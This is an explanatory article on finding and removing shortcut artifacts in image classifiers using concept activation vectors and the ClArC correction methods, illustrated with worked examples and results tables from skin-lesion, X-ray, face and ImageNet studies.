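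In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) respond to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the person with a neural network classifier. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 networks that used the artifact and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the network it came from used the artifact, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing.

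With relevance maps, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on simple flat shapes and 99 to 100% of the time on rendered three-dimensional shapes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that didn't contain the artifact and came from a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would have alerted a person.

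Relevance maps can therefore contain much more information about a shortcut than people can see, which is encouraging for automated analysis. But the classifier learned from 140 networks whose shortcuts were already known, and someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such collection. SpRAy works without one, but it can use only the differences among a single network's maps.

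## Turning a cluster into artifact labels and a direction in the network

When an analyst decides that a cluster reflects a shortcut, its images get the artifact label "yes" and the rest of the class gets "no". A graded property such as background brightness has no natural "yes" value, so Delzer and Bender choose arbitrarily which value gets that label.

Some corrections need only these labels because they just change how much each group counts in training. Others add the artifact to images, remove it or penalise the network for using it, so they also need a description of the artifact. That description can be a template, a mask or a direction in the network's activations.

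### Templates, masks and directions

Anders and colleagues describe an artifact by a function that turns a clean image into one with the artifact. They prefer adding to removing, since an opaque watermark destroys the pixels underneath and nothing can restore them exactly. For a watermark, they cut a template out of an affected image by hand and blend it into others:

$$h(x) = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha z$$

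Here $x$ is the clean image, $z$ is the watermark and $\alpha$ is the watermark's opacity at each pixel, which is zero outside the watermark. If a half-transparent white watermark (value 1) covers a dark pixel (value 0.2), the pixel's value becomes 0.6.

A template is enough for the watermark on the garbage trucks, which looks the same and sits in the same corner every time. Coloured plasters in skin photographs vary in shape and position, so each image needs its own mask marking the plaster's pixels. Masks make it possible to cut out many different plasters and paste them elsewhere, or to measure how much relevance falls on them. However, drawing a mask takes far longer than answering yes or no.

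A template would not work for the mannequin heads in the "stole" class, which appear in any pose and at any size. Masks could mark the heads, but wouldn't give a general way of adding a head to another picture. A mask can't isolate a change in brightness, which affects every pixel. For artifacts like these, it is better to describe their effect on the network's activations, which requires only the yes-or-no labels.

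### Concept activation vectors

A hidden layer with *m* units turns an image into *m* activations, which form a point in *m*-dimensional space. An artifact may shift these points in roughly the same direction whatever else the image shows. A concept activation vector (CAV) is an estimate of that direction, computed from images with and without the artifact.

The usual method is to train a linear classifier to predict the artifact label from the activations, and to use its weights as the CAV. With ridge regression, one of several suitable classifiers, the weights $h$ and the constant $b$ minimise

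$$\sum_i \left(t_i - h^\top a_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$$

where $a_i$ is the list of activations for image *i*, $t_i$ is its artifact label and λ controls how strongly the method discourages large weights. Most researchers use a support vector machine (SVM) instead, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two sets of images.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that this is the wrong goal when the aim is to describe the artifact. A classifier may use anything that helps to separate the images, including units that the artifact doesn't affect. They propose the pattern CAV, which reverses the regression and predicts the activations from the label:

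$$\min_{h,\,b} \sum_i \lVert a_i - t_i h - b \rVert^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

The covariance has one entry per unit, which measures how that unit's activation changes with the label. If the labels are 1 and 0, the formula reduces to the average activation of images with the artifact minus the average of those without it. The formula has no settings to tune, whereas a classifier's weights depend on λ and, when there are few images, on the random seed.

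### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has two units with activations

$$x_1 = q + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where *q* is the artifact label (1 or 0) and *n* is noise, meaning anything unrelated to the artifact, such as how dark a skin lesion is. The artifact raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the second alone, so its true direction is (1, 0).

Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise and leaves exactly *q*, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). It recognises the artifact perfectly, but its weight vector points 45° away from the artifact's direction. The difference of the averages gives the artifact's direction, (1, 0), because the noise is the same on average in both sets.

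The error matters if a correction projects the direction out, which means removing the activations' component along it. The artifact's shift of (1, 0) has a component of (0.5, −0.5) along (1, −1). Subtracting this leaves (0.5, 0.5), so part of the artifact's effect remains and has spread to the second unit. Projecting out (1, 0) removes the whole shift. The table shows both for two values of the noise.

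| Image | Activations | (1, −1) projected out | (1, 0) projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 2, no artifact | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| *n* = 2, artifact | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) |
| *n* = −1, no artifact | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| *n* = −1, artifact | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) |

If a unit in the next layer adds the two activations, projecting out (1, −1) doesn't reduce the artifact's effect on that unit. The artifact raises the unit's input by 1 both before and after the projection. Testing the unit's response to a small step along (1, −1) would also fail to detect its sensitivity to the artifact, because the step doesn't change the sum.

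Even the correct projection deletes the first unit's information about the lesion, because it sets that unit to zero for every image. The second unit carries the same information here, but a real network may not have a duplicate.

Differences in scale between activations can make the classifier's direction much worse. If the first activation is ten times larger, so that $x_1 = 10(q + n)$, the weights (0.1, −1) recover *q* exactly, but their direction is 84° from the true one and consists almost entirely of the unit that the artifact doesn't affect. Rescaling the activations first reduces the problem, but according to Pahde and colleagues, people commonly skip this step.

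They also work out how far the classifier should tilt in a more general case. The shared noise has a variance of 1 and lies along a line at an angle τ to the second axis, and each unit has further noise of its own with variance σ². Among weights of the form (1, *w*), the ones that let through the least noise have

$$w = -\frac{\sin\tau\,\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

With τ at 45° and no separate noise, *w* is −1, as in the example. With σ² at 0.5, *w* is −0.5 and the tilt is about 27°. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression, another common classifier, is expected to fit better with these tilted weights than with the true direction, so more data doesn't fix the tilt.

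### Measurements in real networks

To measure the error in real networks, Pahde and colleagues planted artifacts whose true direction they could compute. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. A third dataset consisted of synthetic birds whose classes were each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. They ran each picture through the network with and without the feature to get the actual shift, then calculated the cosine similarity between that shift and each CAV. The similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

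Pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, on all three datasets. The SVM's CAVs better separated images with the feature from images without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend classifiers for detecting an artifact and pattern CAVs for describing its effect.

The two kinds of CAV also gave different results in TCAV, a test that measures the share of images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. A result of 0.5 suggests no influence, and 0 or 1 a consistent one. The networks for the synthetic birds had to use the defining part, because every other part was random. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs gave the most extreme result possible for all ten classes, while classifier CAVs understated the networks' dependence on the defining part. For ResNet-18, both kinds of CAV gave the extreme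 result.

The effect on corrections depended heavily on the network. When Pahde and colleagues penalised VGG-16 for sensitivity to the timestamp's direction, the share of relevance on the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern CAV, but only to 54–60% with classifier CAVs. On ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, no CAV lowered it by more than three percentage points.

Planted artifacts are a favourable case for the pattern CAV. If timestamps are added to randomly chosen melanoma images, the images with and without them differ in nothing else on average, so the difference between the two sets' average activations will be close to the true shift caused by the timestamp. Natural artifacts are not randomly distributed, so the pattern CAV also includes every other feature that is more common in one set than in the other.

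### Why both sets should come from one class

The class is the most obvious feature that can get mixed into the artifact direction. Suppose one unit responds to copyright tags and another to horses. Tagged horses have activations of (1, 1), untagged horses (0, 1) and untagged pictures of other things (0, 0). Comparing tagged horses with untagged pictures of other things gives the direction (1, 1), and a correction based on it would suppress horses along with the tag. Comparing tagged horses with untagged horses gives (1, 0), which includes only the tag.

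Anders and colleagues therefore define the artifact's direction as the difference between the averages within the affected class. SpRAy is convenient for this because it clusters one class at a time and its labels already divide that class in two.

A direction computed from one class may still fit other classes badly. When Anders and colleagues projected out the tint's direction for the coloured digits, the results varied widely across the ten versions of the dataset. They suspect that a CAV computed from one digit doesn't always carry over to the others. This is plausible because the tint affects only the pixels of the strokes, which are in different places in a 1 and an 8.

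If every image in the class has the artifact, the class has no clean images to compare them with. One solution is to paste the artifact into clean images from elsewhere and average the shift between each image and its edited copy. This works in any class and changes nothing else in the picture, but it requires a template or masks, so it doesn't help with the mannequin heads.

### Checking a direction

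A CAV is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so nobody can tell by reading it whether it represents the artifact. Anders and colleagues check it with LRP. They cut the network off after the chosen layer, attach the concept classifier there, and trace the classifier's score back to the pixels. Each unit in that layer starts with a relevance equal to its activation times its weight in the CAV. For example, three units with activations of 3, 2 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.6 have relevances of 2.4, −0.2 and 0.3, which sum to the classifier's score of 2.5 (leaving out the constant). If the heatmap highlights the artifact, the classifier is detecting it.

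For the blue digits, most of the relevance was correctly in the red and green colour channels, since white pixels are bright in all three channels and tinting them blue changes the red and green ones. For the computer-drawn laptop lids, the heatmap from layer 4 of VGG-16 highlighted the whole outline, but the one from layer 10 highlighted only its corners. For the bare chests in the "swimming trunks" class, the heatmap was diffuse at layer 4 and clear at layer 10. Comparing heatmaps from several layers is therefore a good way to choose which layer to use for computing the CAV.

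A direction can be wrong even when its heatmap looks convincing. In the two-dimensional example, when an image contains the artifact and a lesion of *n* = 2, the classifier with weights (1, −1) gives the first unit a relevance of 3 and the second −2. LRP passes 1 of the 3 to the artifact's pixels and 2 to the lesion's. It also passes the −2 to the lesion's pixels, so their total is zero. The heatmap therefore shows only the artifact, although the direction is 45° off. The true direction, (1, 0), gives a worse-looking heatmap, with twice as much relevance on the lesion as on the artifact.

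Another check is to add the CAV to the activations of other images and see whether the scores shift towards the affected class, as Anders and colleagues did with the mannequin heads. If removing the same vector then restores the scores, we learn little about the artifact, because the correction removes exactly what the test added.

Pahde and colleagues instead examined the units with the largest entries in the CAV by looking at the image regions for which each unit was most relevant. The pattern CAV's main units responded to the timestamp, while some of the SVM CAV's main units responded to unrelated things. When the artifact can be edited into or out of a picture, the most direct check is to compare the CAV with the shift in activations that the edit causes.

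In the "stole" class, the rounded picture corners passed the heatmap check at both layer 4 and layer 10, since the concept classifier's relevance was on the corners. Projecting the CAV out at layer 4 reduced the network's reliance on them, as intended. But doing the same at layer 10 mainly reduced the relevance of the blue stole, and the relevance of the corners increased.

The corners never appeared without that stole and its wearer, so the CAV mixed all three together. Pattern CAVs would have the same problem, and more pictures of the same kind wouldn't help. Anders and colleagues conclude that example images cannot define this artifact properly. But rounded corners are easy to draw, so adding them to other pictures would probably isolate the corners' direction.

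### Getting masks from a direction

Tracing a CAV back to the pixels can also replace much of the work of drawing masks. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) start with labels from SpRAy clusters or from images that strongly involve a suspicious hidden unit. They train a linear classifier on the labels and run LRP back from its score, as in the heatmap check. They then threshold each heatmap to get a mask, which they use to cut out the artifact and paste it into clean test images. Because the masks mark pixels, they work for any network, not just the one used to make them. However, a pasted plaster may cover part of the lesion, and the network may then fail because it can't see that part rather than because it relies on the plaster.

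Their second source of labels, inspecting hidden units, was necessary because it revealed a shortcut that no SpRAy cluster matched. In the hand X-rays, the network used the letter "L" that radiologists place next to the hand to mark the side of the body. All hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, which makes the letter look larger beside a small child's hand, so its size indicates the child's age. A plausible reason for the missing cluster is that the letter's size varies smoothly with age, much like the opacity of the watermark in Delzer and Bender's smiling faces.

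The quality of such masks varies a lot. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde et al., 2025) compared automatic masks with the true ones for two planted artifacts, measuring overlap as the area both masks cover divided by the area at least one covers. For a timestamp on images from inside the digestive tract, the overlap in ResNet-50 was 0.42 after the first of the network's four blocks and 0.68 after the second. The share of relevance inside the true mask was highest after the third block, at 74%.

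For a black surround like the one seen through a microscope, the overlap never exceeded 0.16 in ResNet-50 or VGG-16. Both networks used only the edge of the circle, so the masks missed most of the black area. The heatmap may accurately show what the network uses, but the mask cuts out only a thin ring of the artifact.

### Finding missed images

Clustering often misses some of the images with an artifact, and the same 2025 study uses a first CAV to look for them. The score of an image is the projection of its activations onto the CAV:

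$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

A person looks at the highest-scoring images without the artifact label and labels the ones that have the artifact. The corrected labels give a better CAV, which gives a new ranking, and the process repeats until the labels stop changing. Pahde and colleagues use SVMs rather than pattern CAVs here because the goal is to detect the artifact.

They measure the quality of the ranking by its AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and its average precision. The AUC can be close to 1 even when the ranking is of little use for finding a rare artifact. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have the artifact, and 200 clean images rank above all of them. The AUC is 0.98, but the person has to go through 200 clean images before finding the first artifact. Average precision reflects this problem. To compute it, they take the share of images so far that have the artifact at each artifact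 image in the ranking, then average these shares, which gives only 0.19 in this example.

The table gives the results for unseen test images, measured after the third block of ResNet-50. The last column gives the results of ranking the images by the best single hidden unit instead of a CAV.

| Artifact | AUC, CAV | Average precision, CAV | Average precision, single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster on skin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
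| Ruler on skin | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Microscope surround (planted) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Timestamp (planted) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Pacemaker in chest X-ray | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Extra brightness (planted) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The CAV did better on every artifact at this layer, and by a wide margin on the microscope surround and the pacemaker. After the fourth block, however, a single unit found pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the CAV. The choice of layer also mattered a lot. In VGG-16, average precision for pacemakers rose from 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer to 0.87 at the tenth.

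For natural artifacts, these figures may be slightly too low because the existing labels contain mistakes. Some of the highest-scoring chest X-rays without a pacemaker label showed a pacemaker, and such finds count as errors in the evaluation. Pahde and colleagues also found unlabelled rulers this way, and a lesion photograph with barely visible skin-marker ink. However, they trained these CAVs on existing or known labels, not on a small, error-prone SpRAy cluster, so a first round in practice could give considerably worse results.

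Some features are artifacts in only one class, like the water in canoe pictures. For these, Pahde and colleagues suggest computing the direction and the scores from the relevance of the hidden units instead of their activations. Relevance is computed for a particular class, so water that counts towards "canoe" can get a high score without affecting the labels for "lakeside".

The procedure as described looks only for missed artifacts and leaves wrong "yes" labels in place. These can be the majority of the "yes" labels. In Delzer and Bender's test, 24 of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy marked as having a bold watermark did not have one. If those 24 faces were a random selection, the difference of the averages would still point in the right direction on average, but it would have only about a fifth of its proper length and could easily be obscured by the variation among 30 faces. If they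 had something else in common, such as a dark background, the direction would tilt towards that. Inspecting the lowest-scoring "yes" images too would catch some of these mistakes with little extra work.

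## Correcting a model by adding or projecting out the artifact

The simplest correction is to delete every image with the artifact and train again, but this also discards useful training data. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright tag, deleting them removes a fifth of the horse examples. Anders and colleagues propose two corrections that keep all the images. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to images of other classes and continues training, so that the artifact no longer predicts the class. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) removes the artifact's direction from the activations without changing the trained weights.

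### How an artifact tilts the decision boundary

Both methods come from a simple example of logistic regression, which computes a score $w^\top x + b$ and converts it into a probability. Suppose images have two features, and classes A and B differ only in the second. A model trained on clean data ignores the first feature. If an artifact raises the first feature in some of the class A training images, the decision boundary (the line where the score is zero) tilts, because a high first feature is now extra evidence for class A. The tilted model still classifies all the training images correctly, so the problem doesn't show up in its training accuracy.

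Suppose a tilted model has *w* = (2, 3) and *b* = −3, and a positive score means class A. The weight of 2 on the first feature is the shortcut.

A-ClArC estimates the artifact as the difference between the average of class A's images with the artifact and the average of those without it. It adds this difference, *v*, to some images of class B:

$$h(x) = x + v$$

Adding *v* = (1, 0) moves a class B image from (0.2, 0.3) to (1.2, 0.3). Its score rises from −1.7 to 0.3, so the model now mistakes it for class A. Further training reduces such mistakes by lowering the first weight, until the artifact no longer helps tell the classes apart. In the two-dimensional demonstration by Anders and colleagues, the boundary returned almost to where it would have been without the artifact.

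For photographs, A-ClArC can paste a template of the artifact into the pixels. In a hidden layer it needs a concept activation vector *v*, scaled to length 1, and a reference point *z*, the average activations of images with the artifact:

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z$$

The matrix $vv^\top$ projects *x* onto *v*. The formula replaces this projection with the value typical of artifact images and leaves the part of *x* perpendicular to *v* unchanged. During training, A-ClArC applies the change to a random share of the images. It updates only the layers after the one where the change is applied, because updating earlier layers could change how the network represents the artifact, so that *v* no longer matches it.

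### What adding the artifact achieved

Anders and colleagues tested A-ClArC on coloured digits. They took networks trained with a tint on a fifth of one digit's images and trained them for ten more passes through the data, with the tint on a fifth of every digit's images. Before the correction, some networks had an accuracy of only about 10% on a fully tinted test set, which is what a network would get by always predicting the same digit. Afterwards, all of them did almost as well on tinted digits as on the ordinary test set, where accuracy was about 99%. The correction used exactly the same tint as the test, so this result shows how well A-ClArC works when the artifact can be reproduced perfectly.

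VGG-16 was fine-tuned on 100 ImageNet classes with an artifact pasted into 20% or 50% of the training images. Each corrected network was compared with one that had the same extra training but no pasted artifacts. This is a useful control because extra training alone can change how a network uses an artifact.

When every validation image contained the artifact, A-ClArC clearly improved accuracy for the Chinese characters on cartons. For the jigsaw pattern, accuracy collapsed in the comparison network but was about 50% with A-ClArC. The gain was slight for the pasted mannequin head, very slight at best for the watermark on garbage trucks, and not visible for the Alibaba watermark.

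Most of the weak results occurred because there was little accuracy to recover. Pasting the garbage truck watermark onto other images had barely lowered it. A-ClArC still reduced the relevance on this watermark, and more consistently than ordinary training did. On the carton images, ordinary training even increased the relevance of the characters.

None of the corrections visibly lowered accuracy on unaltered images. A small drop would not necessarily have been a bad sign, because the unaltered validation images also contain the artifact, and a network that stops using it will misclassify some images that the artifact had made easy.

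Anders and colleagues also ran A-ClArC in hidden layers on four artifacts, this time mixing the CAV and the activations in equal parts. For all four, the resulting networks were far more accurate than the comparison networks on images with the CAV added, and at the best layer they were nearly as accurate as on unaltered images. The input layer worked best for the jigsaw pattern and layer 10 for the mannequin heads.

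The relevance maps showed more mixed results. In a jigsaw picture of a panda, relevance moved from the cut pieces to the panda's head. For a coloured pattern on ocarinas, a kind of small flute, A-ClArC failed to reduce the relevance of the whole pattern. The ocarina correction had nevertheless passed the accuracy test, because the test measured resistance to the CAV, and the CAV apparently didn't represent the pattern properly.

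### Projecting the artifact out

A-ClArC requires training data and fine-tuning for every artifact, which becomes tedious if people repeatedly find and correct new shortcuts. P-ClArC takes much less work, which is one reason Delzer and Bender chose it for their comparison of correction methods.

P-ClArC uses the same formula as A-ClArC does in hidden layers,

$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + vv^\top z$$

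but *z* is now the average of clean images. Every image gets the same, clean value along *v*, whether it has the artifact or not. In a deep network, the formula becomes an extra layer after the chosen one. In logistic regression, it can be absorbed into the weights:

$$w' = (I - vv^\top)\,w, \qquad b' = b + w^\top vv^\top z$$

For the tilted model, let *v* = (1, 0) and *z* = (0.2, 1). The new weights are (0, 3), so the model ignores the first feature. The new bias is −3 + 2 × 0.2 = −2.6.

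An artifact image at (1.2, 0.5) originally scores 2.4 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.9, which puts it in class A. After the correction it scores 1.5 − 2.6 = −1.1, which puts it in class B, so only the artifact had kept it in class A. The average clean image, at (0.2, 1), scores 0.4 before and after the correction.

The new bias keeps the average clean image's score unchanged, but it puts the corrected boundary where the second feature is 2.6/3, or about 0.87, which is very close to class A's clean average of 1. Anders and colleagues suggest that *z* could instead be the average of all class A images, with and without the artifact. If half of them have the artifact and their second feature also averages 1, *z* becomes (0.7, 1), the bias becomes −1.6 and the boundary moves to 0.53. This is farther from class A's average, but the average clean image now scores 1.4 instead of 0.4.

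A-ClArC lets the later layers learn other features, which P-ClArC does not. Anders and colleagues therefore describe P-ClArC as suppressing an artifact rather than unlearning it. They don't expect it to make a network generalise better, but consider it useful partly because it gives a fairer estimate of how well the network performs without the artifact.

They first tried P-ClArC on coloured digits, with the tint added to the pixels of the validation images. The corrected networks were more accurate than the originals when half or all of the images had the tint, although the tint still lowered their accuracy somewhat. As a control, they projected out random directions, and accuracy fell sharply. This control is hard to interpret because a small colour image has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values, and removing one truly random direction should hardly change it.

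### Coloured plasters on skin lesions

A more practical test used ISIC 2019, where coloured plasters appear only next to melanocytic naevi (harmless moles). A network that takes a plaster as evidence of a naevus could miss a melanoma in a patient who wears one. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network that reached 82% accuracy on held-out images.

They then computed a CAV for the plasters, added it to the activations of every image, and measured the average probability of the true class and of "naevus". They repeated the measurement with P-ClArC applied. About half the images are naevi, so the average probability of "naevus" should be near 0.5.

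| Layer | Class | Unaltered | CAV added | CAV added, P-ClArC in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input | Naevus | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | True class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Naevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | about 0.96 |
| 10 | Naevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | about 0.52 |

The recovery at layers 4 and 10 looks almost perfect, but the probabilities are for the training images, which explains why 0.97 is much higher than we would expect from the test accuracy. The way the test altered the images is a bigger problem.

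### Why the recovery is partly built in

The test adds the direction *v*, and P-ClArC then removes the direction *v*. If the test adds some multiple *c* of *v* to an image's activations,

$$h(x + cv) = (I - vv^\top)\,x + c\,(v - v\,v^\top v) + vv^\top z = h(x)$$

because $v^\top v = 1$. The added part disappears completely, whatever *v* stands for. The corrected network then gives the same output as it would have given for the unaltered image, so the only thing left to measure is whether the projection harms unaltered images.

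The two-feature model shows how misleading this test can be. Suppose someone mistakenly chooses the valid feature, *v* = (0, 1). The "corrected" weights are (2, 0) and the bias is 0, so the model now relies only on the artifact. Adding *v* to the average clean image raises the original model's score from 0.4 to 3.4, and the projection brings it back to exactly 0.4, so the correction passes the test even though it removed the wrong feature.

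In practice the recovery need not be exact. Anders and colleagues describe mixing the CAV and the activations in equal parts, which also weakens everything else in the image. Their results still show the problem. At the input layer, adding the CAV lowered the probability of "naevus" to zero, whereas adding a real plaster direction should have raised it. This CAV therefore did not represent the plasters, yet P-ClArC restored most of the lost probability.

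Anders and colleagues recognise this weakness. They require that adding the CAV shift predictions towards the affected class, which rules out the input layer here. They also check the CAV's heatmaps and compare the network's relevance maps before and after the correction.

For the plasters, this check showed a difference between layers 4 and 10 that the probabilities could not show. At layer 4, the CAV's relevance was spread out and fell partly on the mole, and the correction sometimes also took relevance away from the mole. At layer 10, the CAV responded precisely to the plasters, and after the correction the plasters had less relevance and the moles had more.

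The maps are good evidence because they come from real photographs with real plasters, without the CAV added. But they cover only three example images, and people judged them by eye. A heatmap can also look right when the direction is wrong, since relevance from valid features can cancel out. A better test would be to paste plasters into photographs of other lesions and measure how often the diagnosis changes, as with the tinted digits.

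The same caution applies to the ImageNet results. The mannequin direction at layer 4 lowered the average score of the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48. P-ClArC then raised it to 0.87 and returned the score for "stole" to its original 0.11, but the formula would produce much of that recovery for any direction. A more informative result is that P-ClArC changed the average scores by at most 0.03 on unaltered images from the "laptop" and "stole" tests. The relevance maps for "swimming trunks" are also encouraging because, at layer 10, relevance moved from the bare chests to the trunks.

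### Shirt collars and faces

P-ClArC did noticeably worse on Adience, a collection of everyday photographs of faces. Anders and colleagues trained a network to classify the faces as male or female, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out images. Shirt collars are common on the men in this dataset and rare on the women, and the network used them as evidence for "male".

Adding the collar direction at layer 10 raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. With P-ClArC, it fell to 0.40, below the original 0.51. Anders and colleagues offer two explanations for this over-correction: the network may depend heavily on collars, or the CAV may include other male features that often appear with collars. The heatmaps support the second explanation, since the CAV also responded to uncovered ears, which could be a shortcut too but which nobody had decided to remove.

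The direction also transferred poorly to women. Too few women wore collars to provide examples, so the CAV came entirely from photographs of men. On women, it misidentified long hair as a collar in one picture and a pearl necklace as a collar in another. In one photograph of a woman with a collar, the correction increased the collar's relevance.

The table shows how often P-ClArC changed the network's answer on unaltered photographs.

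| Layer | Men: mistakes fixed | Men: correct answers lost | Women: mistakes fixed | Women: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy fell, even though P-ClArC fixed a larger percentage of the mistakes than it spoiled of the correct answers, because a network with 94% accuracy has far more correct answers than mistakes. If that accuracy applied equally to both sexes, 1,000 photographs of women would include 940 correct answers and 60 mistakes. At layer 10, P-ClArC would fix about two of the mistakes and spoil about eight of the correct answers. For 1,000 photographs of men, it would fix five and spoil four.

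A network normally loses some accuracy when it stops using a shortcut that also works on the test set. Because collars were evidence for "male", removing them should mainly reduce accuracy on men. But accuracy fell more on women, even though the correction was meant to make the network fairer to them. This suggests that on women's faces the projection mostly removed something other than collars.

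### Harm to valid features

P-ClArC assumes that the network represents everything except the artifact at right angles to *v*. Clean images would then all have roughly the same value along *v*, and replacing each value with their average would change almost nothing. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

In the two-feature model, a clean image at (0.8, 0.7) might have a high first feature for a legitimate reason. It originally scores 1.6 + 2.1 − 3 = 0.7, which is class A. After the correction it scores 2.1 − 2.6 = −0.5, so it moves to class B even though it never had the artifact. Pahde and colleagues call such harm to valid features "collateral damage".

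The method of estimating *v* can make this worse. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied a similar method, used on text models, that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect a concept and projects out the classifier's weights. They prove that the classifier can pick up features of the main task even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. The classifier is trained to leave the widest possible gap between examples with and without the concept, and using a task feature widens that gap if the feature helps separate the hardest examples.

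Projecting out such a slanted direction can introduce a bias that wasn't there before. Suppose a model predicts someone's profession from two features, profession and gender, with weights (1, 0), so it ignores gender. A gender classifier has the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting this out changes the model's weights to

$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

Two people with a profession value of 0.5 and gender values of 1 and −1 both scored 0.5 before. They now score −0.16 and 0.80, and get different predictions because of their gender.

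In experiments with text classifiers, Kumar and colleagues found that the projection removed more of the task features as the concept's correlation with the task grew. Eventually the classifier was guessing at random. P-ClArC projects only once per artifact, so it should do less damage than a long series of projections, but even the first projection can mix the features. Shortcuts are particularly difficult for this kind of method because a shortcut exists only where an artifact correlates with a class.

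### Correcting only under certain conditions

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) respond to this problem with Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which applies the projection only to images that seem to need it. Their example is a network that uses hurdles to recognise horses. Hurdles have stripes, so removing the hurdle direction from every image could make the network worse at recognising zebras. R-ClArC would not apply the projection to a zebra picture.

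R-ClArC first runs the image through the network as usual. It then checks a condition for each known artifact and, if any artifacts meet theirs, runs the later layers again with those artifacts projected out:

$$h_r(a) = \begin{cases} a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top (a - z) & \text{if any artifact meets its condition} \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the list of activations, and each column of *V* is the CAV of one artifact to remove. The inverse matrix accounts for overlap between the CAVs, and *z* is the average of images without any of these artifacts. For a single artifact, the first line is the P-ClArC formula.

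The condition for applying the correction can be that the network predicts a class linked to the artifact, that a linear classifier detects the artifact, or both. Bareeva and colleagues also suggest checking whether the artifact has high relevance, whether the image belongs to a suspicious cluster of strategies, or whether an expert asks for the correction. They tested only the conditions based on the predicted class and the artifact's presence.

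They first checked how badly real networks violate the right-angle assumption. In one test, they planted a backdoor by putting a green box into a third of the training images of one class of synthetic birds and giving those images the label of the other class. Clean birds of the target class had high values along the box's direction, so projecting that direction out pushed them towards the wrong class. In skin photographs, pale skin and white patches had high values along the direction for light reflections.

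The table gives accuracy on clean birds and on birds with the green box, where R-ClArC acts whenever its classifier detects a box.

| Network | Images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 98.8% | 40.1% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Green box | 12.1% | 100% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | Clean | 98.8% | 59.9% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 | Green box | 27.3% | 0% | 3.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 99.4% | 91.6% | 99.4% |
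| EfficientNet-B0 | Green box | 6.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

For ResNet-18, R-ClArC solved the problem almost completely. P-ClArC's 100% on the same network is weak evidence that it worked, because every bird with a box belongs to one class and P-ClArC made the network assign most birds to that class.

On VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, R-ClArC mostly preserved accuracy on clean birds but didn't remove the backdoor. The percentages for green boxes are consistent with a set of only 33 images, so small differences between them mean little, but the failure on these two of the three networks is obvious.

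Another test had ten classes and ten background objects that served as shortcuts for one of the classes. Using P-ClArC to project out all ten objects for every image reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean birds from 93.3% to 3.6%, worse than guessing. The damage grew with the number of artifacts projected out. Accuracy stayed at 93.3% with R-ClArC, which applied the correction only when the model predicted the affected class and an object was detected.

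### Reflections in skin photographs

In networks trained on ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues also corrected for three natural artifacts: plasters, ink from skin markers, and reflections of a bright light. They measured accuracy on clean photographs and on photographs with a reflection pasted in.

| Network | Images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, artifact | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
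| ResNet-18 | Clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Reflection | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG-16 | Clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| VGG-16 | Reflection | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
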